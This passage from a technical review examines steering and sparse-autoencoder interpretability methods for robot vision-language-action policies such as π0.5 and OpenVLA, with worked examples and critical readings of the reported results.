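If the prediction is inside the target range, from ξ_min to ξ_max, they leave the activations alone. Otherwise, they look for the smallest change u that brings it inside:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to ξ_min ≤ f(x + u) ≤ ξ_max

Any part of u at right angles to w would make the change larger without affecting the prediction, so the best u points along w:

u = (ξ_min − f(x)) w / ‖w‖² if the prediction is too low

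u = (ξ_max − f(x)) w / ‖w‖² if it is too high

The gripper-height probe from the earlier examples has weights (3.2, 0.8) and an offset of 10, so it predicts 14 cm for the activation (1, 1). If the prediction must be at least 16 cm, the formula gives u = 2 × (3.2, 0.8) / 10.88, or about (0.59, 0.15). Adding u changes the activation to about (1.59, 1.15), and the probe then predicts 16 cm.

Buurmeijer and colleagues add u to the activation at every token position. They prove that this is the smallest change to the full set of activations that shifts their average by u. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the procedure adds about 1% to the computing time.

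The formula guarantees only the probe's prediction. Whether the arm rises depends on the later layers and the action expert, which process the individual tokens rather than their average.

Buurmeijer and colleagues first fitted probes to the backbones of π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, using LIBERO and DROID, and to OpenVLA, using BridgeData V2. R² was 0.81–1.00 for the gripper's position and 0.53–0.99 for its orientation. It was lower for the next movement, and about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO. π0.5 had the highest average for continuous quantities on both datasets. In an earlier conference abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues had reported that features were poorly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5, and had attributed this to the models' designs. The full paper finds predictive information in both. It also tests OpenVLA on a different dataset, with a single image and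 no joint readings, so differences in score may not come from the architecture.

Next, they pushed activations along the probe's direction in π0 and π0-FAST. Larger pushes generally produced larger average changes in all six continuous action dimensions, but the gripper's open-or-close command responded less regularly. They ran full rollouts with π0.5, making 100 attempts per method for the bottle test in the table below and 50 for each of the other tests. "Value vectors" is an earlier steering method that overwrites selected activations in the feed-forward layers.

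| Preferred behaviour | Setting | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Probe-based control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a bottle by its base | simulation | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | robot | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender | robot | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven | robot | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

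In the last two tests, a rollout counted as a success if the robot handled the chosen object, even if it didn't complete the blender or oven task. Still, the improvement from about half of rollouts to all 50 is much too large to be chance.

Probe-based control was less necessary for limiting how high the arm lifts an object. It greatly increased the share of rollouts that stayed within the limit, while picking the best of 100 candidate action chunks left that share below 10%. But clipping the motor commands also worked well. Access to the activations is most useful for requests like "grasp the handle", which, unlike a height limit, are not easy to write in terms of motor commands.

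None of these tests shows transfer to a new task. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted their observers to the same 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy that they used as the baseline. An observer that separates rollouts heading for the banana from those heading for the fork may have learned the banana's location or some other detail of the scene. It would have to work with different objects and positions to count as a general control for safe object choice.

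### Steering a quantity that the robot itself changes

A word's attributes, such as gender or language, stay fixed while a language model processes it, but the height of a cup one second from now depends on the movement the policy is about to choose, and that choice depends on the activation. Jeong and colleagues therefore let a probe's weights depend on a candidate movement, as described in the previous section. They use the same idea to ask when pushing the activation will reliably change the outcome.

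In their definition, a quantity allows linear steering if pushing harder in some direction never lowers the quantity's expected future value. This direction may differ from state to state, because the same change in movement can lift a cup from one position and miss it from another.

They prove that such a direction exists under two strong assumptions. One is a perfect linear probe for the future quantity. The other is that the policy chooses each movement u with a probability proportional to

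μ(u) · exp(λ·S(u))

where μ(u) is a base probability, λ is the activation and S(u) is the movement's path signature. Pushing λ by an amount α along the right direction then multiplies each movement's probability by exp(α × future value), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Movements with higher outcomes become more likely, so the average cannot fall.

For the cup in the previous section, one movement leads to a height of 16 cm and another to 7 cm. If they are equally likely, the expected height is 11.5 cm. Steering with α = 0.1 makes the first movement e^0.9, or 2.46, times as likely as the second, which raises the expected height to 13.4 cm. Stronger steering cannot raise it above 16 cm, because steering only changes the odds among movements that the policy could already produce.

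Jeong and colleagues present this formula as a mathematical model, not as a description of how current policies generate actions. Their proof that the probe exists requires the equations of motion to depend linearly on the motor command in any given state. The proof also uses repeated derivatives of those equations, and contact is abrupt, so the conditions probably fit free movement better than the moment when a gripper touches a cup.

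They tested the idea on OpenVLA-OFT with one LIBERO-10 task, in which the robot places two mugs on two plates. From each of 404 simulated states, they executed 32 candidate action chunks and recorded how the mugs moved. A probe given the last-layer activation and the candidate movement predicted the changes in mug position with an R² of 0.90–0.98 on held-out episodes. They conclude that the activation contains information about what an action will do to the objects.

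However, the probe receives the movement as an input, and the movement alone explains much of the change. A simpler probe, which assumes that a movement has the same effect in every state, reached an R² of 0.80–0.95. The evidence that predictions depend on the state is the improvement over this simpler probe. For one coordinate of the yellow-and-white mug, R² rose from 0.80 to 0.90, but most of the other gains were smaller.

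To test steering, Jeong and colleagues shifted the activation just before the small network that converts it into movements, and measured how much the outcome differed between shifts in the positive and negative directions.

| Direction of the push | Change in the white mug's height | Change in the gripper's height |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe for the current value | −2.2 mm | −4.2 mm |
| Action-dependent probe alone | +2.1 mm | +0.4 mm |
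| Action-dependent probe, traced back through the action network | +12.9 mm | +9.8 mm |
| Best direction according to the simulator | +12.9 mm | +9.5 mm |

The successful method computes which change in the activation would make the action network output a movement with a higher predicted outcome. It steadily raised the chosen quantity in 138 of 140 held-out states. So the direction a probe uses to read the current height can be the wrong one for changing it. Buurmeijer and colleagues got useful changes from a probe's own direction, but they intervened in the backbone and often chose features of the behaviour itself, such as the type of grasp.

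Over 2.4 seconds of movement, the strongest steering towards the white mug left the gripper 9 cm from it, compared with 11.8 cm without steering. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug reduced the gripper's distance to that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 cm, but the arm still headed for the white mug. These results come from one task, so they show transfer to new episodes but not to new tasks.

### Steering towards successful rollouts

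In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) record 15 rollouts of a task, divide them into successes and failures, and look for directions in which the activations vary a lot during successes but little during failures. This method does not require choosing a physical quantity.

For each group, they compute a matrix called a conceptor. It gives a direction with variance v the weight

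v / (v + 1/a²)

where the setting a controls how much variance counts as large. They then combine the success conceptor with the opposite of the failure conceptor. If both matrices have the same axes, a direction with weight p in successes and q in failures gets the combined weight

1 / (1/p + 1/(1 − q) − 1)

The weight is 0.73 for a direction with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, and 0.10 for one with p = q = 0.9. While the policy runs, COAST multiplies the activation in each direction by (1 − β) + β × weight. At β = 0.3, it keeps 92% of the activation in the first direction and 73% in the second. The gate therefore never increases the activation, and it shrinks directions common to successes and failures more than those typical of success.

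Miao and colleagues apply this gate at a single layer, which is in the action expert if the policy has one. The table reports the best of their three variants on test rollouts, which use new arrangements of the same tasks. RoboCasa is a kitchen simulator that also changes the layout, objects and lighting in every episode. Diffusion Policy is a robot policy without a vision-language backbone.

| Policy | Benchmark | Unmodified | With COAST |
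|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, early checkpoint | LIBERO-10 | 43% | 80% |
| π0-FAST, early checkpoint | LIBERO-10 | 62% | 84% |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa | 40% | 56% |
| GR00T N1.5 | RoboCasa | 59% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy | RoboCasa | 32% | 46% |

On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, adding a single direction raised success by only 4 percentage points, and steering with SAE features raised it by 17. COAST also improved success by about 40 points on average across three real-robot tasks with 15 trials each.

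The LIBERO gains are partly due to the choice of policy. Fully trained policies rarely fail on LIBERO, so Miao and colleagues used early checkpoints that produced enough failures to compare. They interpret the gains as evidence that the action expert already contains the knowledge it needs but does not fully use it. However, the 15 labelled rollouts also add new information about which activity accompanied success. Fine-tuning on the same 15 rollouts did not help π0.5 on LIBERO-10, so COAST at least makes better use of a small amount of data than fine-tuning does.

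Miao and colleagues also tested whether a gate fitted to one task helps with another. They report that transferred gates keep most of the gain and sometimes beat a gate fitted to the task itself. However, several of the published numbers cannot be right as described. For example, π0.5 starts at 80% in the main results for putting soup and cream cheese in a basket, and they report that the best transferred gate adds 67 points, which would bring the total above 100%. Either the transfer runs had a lower baseline or the values are wrong, so the transfer gains can't be compared with the gains from each task's own gate.

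The table of transfer results lists only the two best sources for each task, so it doesn't show how often transfer fails. For closing a fridge in RoboCasa, the best source raised success by 7 points, and the second best lowered it by 20. Transfer worked better when the two tasks had similar failure activations, but the correlation was modest, at 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa. Measuring that similarity requires failed rollouts of the new task.

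## What features do sparse autoencoders find in robot policies?

Every method in the previous section requires labels, such as the time left in a task or whether a rollout succeeded. Swann and colleagues explored π0.5 and OpenVLA with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which do not need labels. They had also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, but they report on their project page that these directions did not correspond to the episode, the task or progress through the task.

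### One activation per time step

Swann and colleagues ran recorded demonstrations through each policy and saved the residual stream at several depths. The LIBERO data consist of 1,693 demonstrations of 40 tasks. For DROID, they sampled 2,000 of about 75,000 recordings, with 1,545 different instructions, and deliberately included 250 failures.

| Where the SAE reads | Layers | Features per SAE | Active at a time |
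|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, backbone | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 2,048 | 100 |
| π0.5, action expert | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 1,024 | 64 |
| OpenVLA | 0, 8, 16, 24, 31 | 2,048 | 100 |

Each SAE encodes one vector per time step, the average of the layer's activations over all token positions. In the backbone of π0.5, 768 of those positions hold image patches, and storing each token's vector separately would have taken about 3.5 terabytes per layer for the DROID sample. Swann and colleagues also argue that the time step is the natural unit for a robot, since each one pairs an observation with an action. However, averaging makes it harder to tell which object or word a signal came from.

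Before encoding, they subtract a learned offset from the vector, subtract the mean of its entries and divide by the length of the result. With an offset of zero, the activations (2, 4) and (4, 8) both become (−0.71, 0.71), so both activate the same features equally strongly. The decoder restores the mean and length afterwards. An extra training term revives dead features by drawing on those that have been inactive for 500 training steps to reconstruct whatever the active features missed.

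Swann and colleagues drew 20 features at random from each of six SAEs and labelled them by hand. They judged 95 of the 120 features (79%) interpretable, with a higher share in the earlier layers they sampled (85%) than in the later ones (73%). Sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way for the total, but the judgements themselves are a larger source of uncertainty. The researchers rated their own features, and they report neither agreement between raters nor a comparison with random directions. That comparison matters because a person might also find something in common among the ten episodes where a random direction scores highest.

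"Interpretable" is also a generous label, because a feature that is active throughout one demonstration and nowhere else can qualify.

### Grasping, carrying and finishing

The clearest features follow the phases of a pick-and-place task. Swann and colleagues report four of these, all from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, that are active in more than 99% of the LIBERO demonstrations.

F128 rises as the gripper moves into place above an object and keeps rising as the object becomes centred in the wrist camera's view. F1129 becomes active when the gripper grasps the object and again when it puts the object down. F1902 is active between those two moments, and its activation grows roughly linearly as the object approaches its destination. F445 becomes active near the end, when the gripper reaches the goal. In tasks with two objects, F445 is active mainly for the second, so Swann and colleagues interpret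 it as a signal that the whole task is nearly complete.

Like a probe, a feature that seems to represent one of these phases could instead track elapsed time. This is less likely for the grasping and alignment features, because F1129 is active twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two, and F128 becomes active again after the object has been put down if the arm returns to a position directly above it. It is harder to rule out for F1902, because the distance to the goal shrinks as the time spent carrying grows. Steering experiments, which a later section examines, can help distinguish between these explanations.

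The DROID features are less tidy, as one would expect from real kitchens and offices:

| Feature | When it is active | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| F158 | at transitions, such as reaching the grasp position or nearing the goal | covers several different events |
| F586 | during pinch grasps of thin objects, such as plate edges or sugar packets | about half as strong for cans and blocks |
| F165 | when the target is visible between the open jaws | also active early on, when the gripper passes over other objects |
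| F399 | while the gripper closes on an object and while it places one | blurrier timing than F1129 on LIBERO |

In a recording with eight bottles, F158 switched on 16 times, each time when a bottle came into the wrist camera's view or the goal plate became visible during a grasp. F586 responds more weakly to wide objects, which suggests that it carries some information about how far the gripper is open.

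Features also change with depth. At layer 0 of the backbone, activity patterns still resemble those of the input embeddings. In the action expert, features are active for stretches separated by grasps, and Swann and colleagues interpret them as characteristic directions of motion. The pattern is similar for LIBERO and DROID, even though the LIBERO policy outputs gripper poses and the DROID policy outputs joint positions. Late backbone layers resemble the action expert more than they do the early ones, perhaps because π0.5's backbone also learned to output discrete action tokens.

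Two checks address whether these features are artifacts of the SAE. Swann and colleagues trained seven SAEs from different random starting points on the same LIBERO activations, and the most active features in an example episode reappeared with similar timing. They also trained an SAE on SigLIP, a vision encoder that had never processed robot data. That SAE's features were active much more densely and did not follow grasps or other events, so Swann and colleagues conclude that the robot policy's features emerge during robot training.

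SigLIP is a weak baseline for that conclusion because it lacks the language-model layers that the highlighted features come from. The unmodified PaliGemma would be a fairer comparison. Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe already worked fairly well on PaliGemma, so a rougher version of F445 might exist before any robot training.

### Separating general from memorised features

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features one by one, so Swann and colleagues built an automatic test. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many different episodes, and memorised if it is tied to a few demonstrations or one or two scenes. The test uses four statistics:

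- Episode coverage, c, is the share of all episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- Onset count, ō, is how often the feature switches on in an episode, averaged over the episodes in which it is active.
- Peak activation, ā, is the feature's highest strength in an episode, averaged over the same episodes.
- Relative run length, ℓ, is how long the feature stays on each time, as a share of the episode's length, again averaged over those episodes.

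A logistic classifier combines them into a probability that the feature is general. For LIBERO, the published formula is

P(general) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = −4.20 + 1.89ō + 1.80c + 0.52ā − 0.36ℓ

In an invented example, feature A is active in 90% of episodes. In a typical episode of 100 steps, it is on for steps 20–29 and again for steps 60–79. It therefore has two onsets and stays on for an average of 15 steps each time, so ℓ is 0.15. Feature B is active in 2% of episodes and stays on for 80 consecutive steps.

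| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Episode coverage, c | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Onset count, ō | 2 | 1 |
| Peak activation, ā | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Relative run length, ℓ | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Score, s | 1.30 | −2.30 |
| P(general) | 0.79 | 0.09 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, A is general and B is memorised. B has the higher peak, but peak activation barely affects the result.

Swann and colleagues fitted the LIBERO classifier, which they also used for OpenVLA, to 30 features they labelled by hand, 15 of each type, from a single layer. They fitted a separate classifier for DROID. In the DROID classifier, coverage has the largest weight (2.36), onset count has a weight of 0.74, less than half its LIBERO weight, and long runs count more heavily against a feature (−1.04) than they do for LIBERO. When they left out one labelled feature at a time and predicted its label from the other 29, the LIBERO classifier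 was right every time and the DROID classifier was right 29 times out of 30.

Applied to all the features in the sampled backbone layers, the classifiers give these results:

| Policy and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The highlighted grasping and carrying features are therefore in a small minority. In layer 5 of the LIBERO policy, only 32 of 2,044 features count as general. Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data lead to more general features. They also see a link to *LIBERO-PRO*, a benchmark on which success rates above 90% on the original tasks can drop to nearly zero when the tasks are systematically changed.

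### How much of the memorisation is real?

The classifier's near-perfect accuracy on labelled features is less impressive than it looks, because Swann and colleagues excluded ambiguous features from the labelling, so it had to separate only clear cases. They also consulted onset count and episode coverage when they assigned the labels, so the labels depend to some extent on the same measurements that the classifier uses as inputs.

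The LIBERO formula also makes it almost impossible for a feature that switches on once per episode to count as general. Even if the feature is briefly active in every episode, its score is about −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51, plus a small contribution from its peak, so P(general) is about 0.38. The peak would have to be close to 1 for the feature to pass the cut-off.

In a real example from Swann and colleagues, feature F1939 is active during the first 20 steps of 73% of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene, and seems to represent the arm's starting position. The formula gives it a probability of 0.27, so it counts as memorised.

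Features for uncommon objects have a similar problem on DROID. F1381 is active in 116 of the 135 episodes with "lid" in the instruction, across metal, glass, paper and plastic lids. It is also active in 336 other episodes, including some in which the robot opens a pot. The feature is general by ordinary standards, but the DROID formula gives it a 0.18 probability of being general. Swann and colleagues describe it as active while the robot grasps a lid, but its relative run length is 0.99, which means it stays on for nearly the whole episode. It may therefore represent the presence of a lid rather than the grasp.

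Both examples also conflict with the published definition of an onset, which requires the activation to exceed 0.1. F1939 and F1381 have average peaks of 0.037 and 0.065, yet each has an onset count of exactly 1. Swann and colleagues must have applied the threshold on some other scale, and anyone who reuses the formula would need to know which one.

The gap between LIBERO and DROID depends partly on their different classifiers. A feature with 1.5 onsets per episode, coverage of 0.4, a peak of 0.1 and a relative run length of 0.1 gets a probability of 0.35 from the LIBERO formula and 0.55 from the DROID formula, so it would count as memorised on LIBERO and general on DROID. A more lenient formula for DROID is defensible, because being active in 40% of episodes is stronger evidence of generality when there are 1,545 tasks than when there are 40. But without a result from one common formula,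 it is unclear how much of the difference between 97.4% and 89.2% comes from the policies. The OpenVLA figure is even harder to interpret, because the paper's appendix names a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, while the activations come from LIBERO-Goal. If the appendix is right, the policy was not fine-tuned on the suite used to collect the activations.

Some of the memorisation may also come from the SAE itself. Each backbone SAE on LIBERO has 2,048 features for 1,693 demonstrations, which is more than one per demonstration. Image patches dominate the averaged vectors, and the images differ between demonstrations, so reserving features for particular demonstrations could efficiently reduce the reconstruction error. An SAE trained on an entirely different network might do the same. The repeated runs with different starting points don't rule this out, since they all used the same demonstrations.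 It would be better to train the SAE on some of the demonstrations and calculate the statistics on the rest, or to apply the classifier to a network that has had no robot training.

Swann and colleagues compared several versions of π0.5 during fine-tuning on DROID. One used knowledge insulation, a training method that stops the action expert's training signal from changing the backbone. Longer training was generally associated with lower episode coverage and longer runs, while knowledge insulation had the opposite effect. The table gives the median probability for the features in layer 5.

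| Training | Median P(general) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 0.190 |
| 30,000 steps | 0.181 |
| 60,000 steps | 0.179 |
| 90,000 steps | 0.181 |
| With knowledge insulation | 0.206 |

Swann and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the statistics could track generality during training without rollouts. The differences are tiny compared with the distance to the 0.5 cut-off. Physical Intelligence also used knowledge insulation, a method meant to preserve general knowledge, for both π0.5 policies in the earlier table, yet about nine in ten DROID features still fell in the memorised class. If fine-tuning were the main cause of that high share, the training method would probably matter more.

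*Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the four statistics to compare VLAs with world action models, which predict future camera images as well as actions. The two designs have no directly matching layers, so the paper trains SAEs on activations with comparable roles (those for the current image, the predicted future and the action). It also adds three measures and fits a classifier that can assign more than two labels. Features such as the starting position or the lid could then have a class of their own, although fitting the classifier still requires labels from manual inspection.

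### When one direction is too few

Swann and colleagues averaged over tokens mainly to save storage, but they also tried a finer version. They averaged the patches of each camera image into one vector and kept the roughly 21 text tokens separate. In this version, feature F225 was active on the nouns in an instruction but not on the verbs or images. Feature F1659 was active on the word "pot" and on images of a lid being placed on a pot, though only in a narrow set of episodes. Fewer than ten features per layer looked general, and the words that activated them most were often "the" and "and". Swann and colleagues suspected that they needed more data.

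*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses a training set of about 52 million activations per layer from 45,344 DROID episodes, with every image, text and state token kept separate. That is about 90 times as many activations as in Swann and colleagues' DROID sample. The study covers π0.5 and two other open policies, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot.

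It also questions the assumption that a feature should be a single direction. A direction suits a concept that varies only in how strongly it is present. But many quantities in robotics, such as gripper position or camera angle, vary continuously in several ways at once, and their activations may lie on a curve or surface.

Suppose a policy represents the gripper's angle θ as the activation (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle. An SAE has four features, pointing right, up, left and down, and can use only one at a time. At 45°, the activation is (0.71, 0.71). The SAE uses the feature pointing right with a strength of 0.71 and returns (0.71, 0), with a squared error of 0.5. More directions around the circle or a second active feature would reduce the error, but the SAE would still spread one angle over several features, and a researcher would have to discover afterwards that they represent the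 same angle.

The proposed alternative, a block-sparse featurizer, groups the entries of the code into blocks of b numbers. The encoder computes a code for every block, keeps the k blocks whose codes are longest and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

where z_g holds the b numbers for block g and D_g is a small matrix that maps them back to the activation. In the circle example, one block of two numbers is enough. Its code is (0.71, 0.71), which rebuilds the activation exactly. The length of the code, here 1, measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction gives the angle. An ordinary SAE is the special case b = 1.

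Most of the experiments compare 21 active blocks of three with an SAE that has 63 active features, so both use 63 numbers per activation. During training, the limit on active blocks applies on average across a batch, so a complicated activation can use more blocks than a simple one.

A variant called Fisher-weighted penalises reconstruction errors more heavily when they have a larger effect on the probability of the robot's action. Ordinary training penalises errors of the same size equally, even in directions that don't influence the action. The variant uses the gradient g, which measures how sensitive the log-probability of the policy's action is to each entry of the activation. A small reconstruction error e changes that log-probability by about e·g, and the variant penalises the average of (e·g)². If g were always (2, 0), an error of 0.1 in the first entry would add 0.04 to this average,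 and the same error in the second entry would add nothing. The full penalty keeps some weight on ordinary errors so that the second entry is not ignored. The variant reconstructs activations less accurately than ordinary training but preserves the action probabilities better.

### Whole quantities instead of fragments

In MolmoAct2, one block represents the gripper. Its codes form an X when plotted, and vary with how far the gripper is open and which side of the gripper an image patch belongs to. The matched SAE has exactly one feature for each side. Another MolmoAct2 block represents readings of the robot's own state. Its codes lie on three looping curves, and vary with the value of a reading and which part of the state it describes.

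A block in layer 3 of π0.5 is active on containers in both camera views and on words for containers in the instruction. Related words fall in different regions of the block. Several SAE features divide up the same words. In MolmoBot, which learned entirely from simulated data, a block varies with the camera's position relative to the robot.

In layer 7 of π0.5, a block varies with the gripper's position in space. This version of π0.5 receives joint angles, so it would have to calculate the position from them rather than copy it from the input. The block is active mainly at image positions that carry no useful visual content, which suggests that the backbone uses them as storage. However, the published plot covers a single episode in which gripper position and time vary together, so the block could be tracking time instead.

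In the study, SAEs split these quantities across several features far more often than they missed one. The splitting still matters for interpretation, because a researcher who looks at one SAE feature for the left side of a gripper may not realise that another covers the right side.

Splitting could also inflate the share of features that Swann and colleagues' test counts as memorised. Invented feature A had a coverage of 0.9 and a probability of 0.79. If an SAE split the same quantity among ten features, each active in a different tenth of the episodes where A was active, each would have a coverage of 0.09 and a probability of 0.46. The test would then count one general quantity as ten memorised features. Nobody has measured how often this happens in π0.5.

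Blocks generally did better than SAE features in the numerical comparison on MolmoAct2. A linear probe predicted ten quantities, such as gripper state and episode progress, better from the single best block for each than from the single best SAE feature, particularly in middle and late layers. Removing one block also changed the predicted movement more than removing one SAE feature. But a block of three contains three numbers and an SAE feature only one, so comparing them one to one favours blocks. A fairer test would compare each block with the best three SAE features together.

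When the researchers allowed 16 numbers per block, the effective number of dimensions averaged about 5.3, so most blocks seem to need more than one direction but far fewer than 16. This doesn't prove that each block holds a single concept, because quantities that often occur together could end up in the same block.

### From a feature back to the demonstrations

The study supports one feature, F1515, with stronger evidence than a plot. F1515 is a block in layer 9 of π0.5 that seems to represent recovery from a failed grasp, when the robot has closed its gripper on nothing and must try again. In a small set of labelled robot rollouts, it was active in 56 of 81 recovery time steps and in none of the 25 time steps of successful grasping.

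The researchers used F1515 to search the full DROID dataset and found such moments in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes, typically lasting about a second. They then trained a new version of π0.5 on the same data but switched off the training signal for any action chunk that overlapped these moments, which removed 1.4% of the action tokens. If F1515 marks recovery, the new policy should be worse at recovering but otherwise normal.

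To test this, they closed the robot's gripper by hand just before a grasp and measured how long the policy took to reopen it. For comparison, they trained other policies with a similar amount of data masked, but used other methods to choose which data to mask. They induced no failures in the ordinary task in the last column, which each policy attempted 20 times.

| How the masked data were chosen | Time to reopen | Success on an ordinary task |
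|---|---|---|
| Nothing masked | 3.1 s | 90% |
| At random | 4.3 s | 100% |
| Similarity to labelled recoveries | 3.5 s | 100% |
| Single direction separating recoveries from other frames | 5.0 s | 65% |
| Estimated influence on recovery actions | 5.7 s | 100% |
| F1515 | 12.9 s | 100% |

Masking the moments selected by feature F1515 made the robot take about four times as long to reopen its gripper, without reducing its performance on the ordinary task. The paper's text gives different figures for the same experiment, an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials, while its table lists 15 trials. The effect is much larger than that of any of the alternatives in both versions.

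The result is good evidence that F1515 picks out the demonstrations from which π0.5 learns to recover. It is weaker evidence for using blocks rather than SAE features, because the researchers did not train a policy on data selected with SAE features. They report that several SAE features overlap with F1515, and combining them might have identified the same moments.

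## How are features matched to named concepts and events?

Swann and colleagues' classifier sorts features into general and memorised but does not name them. Researchers have automated this naming for language models. A second model generates a label from the passages on which a feature is most active, and they test whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new passages. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out that this method relies on readable text, whereas a robot policy outputs movements.

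A robot's text instruction stays the same for the whole rollout. If a feature is most active during "put the bowl on the stove", the instruction doesn't show whether the feature marks the grasp, the lift or the release.

Another shortcut borrowed from language models is to check which vocabulary words a direction most resembles. In π0.5, the backbone has a vocabulary but the action expert does not, and Grant and colleagues used this method on neurons in the backbone's feed-forward layers. In the last layer, they linked 40% of the 16,384 neurons to motion verbs such as "pick" and "push", compared with 26% in the first layer. From the first layer to the last, the share linked to the gripper rose from 6% to 18%, while the share linked to objects fell from 22% to 18%.

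Adding a direction that resembles a word to a model's activations doesn't necessarily have a matching effect on the robot. Jin and colleagues selected six directions resembling "red" and six resembling "yellow", then added them to the activations of a fine-tuned π0.5 as a real arm approached coloured chips. In ten rollouts per condition, the arm did not consistently move towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random directions.

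### Comparing tasks with and without a concept

Grant and colleagues match SAE features to concepts by comparing tasks. They start with a name, such as OPEN or BOWL, and use 100–200 episodes for each concept:

1. They divide the episodes into two groups, according to whether the task contains the concept.
2. For each episode, they take each feature's highest activation over the 50 action tokens, so one strongly active token is enough.
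3. They compute Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means in units of standard deviation.
4. They multiply d by the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 active ones.

The resulting contrastive concept score is

score = d × frequency, where d = (mean with the concept − mean without it) / s

and s is the standard deviation, usually the square root of the average of the two groups' variances.

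Suppose feature A has maximum activations of 5, 6 and 7 in three OPEN episodes and 3, 4 and 5 in three episodes without OPEN. The means are 6 and 4, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, so d = 2. Feature B has maximums of 3, 4 and 5 with OPEN and 0, 1 and 2 without it, so d = 3. If A is active in 60% of samples and B in 10%, multiplying d by these shares gives scores of 1.2 for A and 0.3 for B. A ranks higher, even though only B separates the two groups perfectly.

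The score includes frequency because a feature that is rarely active has little influence on the reconstruction. However, this can put highly specific features at a disadvantage. Suppose a concept occurs in two of ten tasks, each task has the same number of samples, and frequency is measured across all ten. A feature that is always active in those two tasks and never in the others has a frequency of 0.2, so even with d = 4 it scores only 0.8. A feature that is active in every sample and slightly stronger in those two tasks, with d = 1, scores 1.0.

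Features for brief events have the same problem if each time step counts as a sample. A feature that is active only while the gripper pulls a drawer handle may have a very high d but a low frequency.

### Which concepts the score finds

Grant and colleagues report 79 different concept names, covering motions, objects and spatial relations, across five VLAs. One of the five, X-VLA, has 0.9 billion parameters and generates actions with a 24-layer transformer. Their earlier anonymous draft has the same total and scoring formula, but different counts for most policies.

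| Policy | SAEs | Concepts, earlier draft | Concepts, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 72 | 43 | 46 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96 | 45 | 45 |
| X-VLA | 120 | 82 | 55 |
| SmolVLA | 146 | 45 | 60 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 87 | 36 | 39 |
| Different names in total | 520+ | 79 | 79 |

The draft's count of 82 concepts for X-VLA exceeds the total of 79 because, according to the later version, three names belong to both the object and spatial categories and are counted twice. That version doesn't state a minimum score for a concept to count as found, so it is hard to tell whether SmolVLA represents more concepts than π0.5. The researchers must choose a name before they can divide the tasks, so the 79 names are not discoveries in the way that an unexpected feature would be.

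For seven concepts in π0.5, Grant and colleagues list the action expert layers where the concept's top feature has the largest total activation. Their table gives these totals in thousands, with layers numbered from 0 to 17.

| Concept | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUT | layer 17 (133) | layer 16 (111) | layer 15 (86) |
| OPEN | layer 15 (103) | layer 16 (79) | layer 13 (71) |
| PUSH | layer 17 (412) | layer 13 (275) | layer 14 (270) |
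| INTERACT | layer 17 (274) | layer 12 (261) | layer 15 (253) |
| BOWL | layer 16 (114) | layer 15 (80) | layer 14 (70) |
| WINE_BOTTLE | layer 16 (128) | layer 14 (116) | layer 17 (104) |
| STOVE | layer 17 (182) | layer 15 (164) | layer 12 (141) |

The summed raw activations for all seven concepts peak in the last three layers. Residual streams often grow in magnitude with depth, so these totals could be largest near the end even if the concepts are no easier to distinguish there. Comparing Cohen's d, a contrastive score, across layers would avoid this problem, because doubling every activation in a layer would double its totals without changing d.

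### Ten tasks and thousands of features

Grant and colleagues also report that a single feature can separate the LIBERO-10 tasks that use a concept from those that don't with 100% accuracy. Their three examples are PUT, which they assign to seven of the ten tasks; OPEN, which they assign to two; and INTERACT, which they assign to one.

With only ten tasks, a feature can easily separate the two OPEN tasks perfectly by chance. If a feature is unrelated to opening and its average activation ranks the tasks in random order, the OPEN tasks have a 1 in 45 chance of ranking highest, because there are 45 ways to choose two tasks out of ten. The smaller of the two dictionary sizes that Grant and colleagues use for the expert is 4,096 features. If that many features all ranked the tasks randomly, about 91 would separate the OPEN tasks perfectly.

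| Concept | Tasks with the concept | Ways to choose that many tasks | Perfect features expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUT | 7 | 120 | 34 |
| OPEN | 2 | 45 | 91 |
| INTERACT | 1 | 10 | 410 |

Real features are not independent random rankings, and some are dead, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They also depend on a feature's activation being similar in every episode of a task. If accuracy is measured on single episodes, a feature whose activation varies a lot within a task would fail. But a feature that responds to a particular scene would be consistent within a task, and Swann and colleagues found many such features in π0.5.

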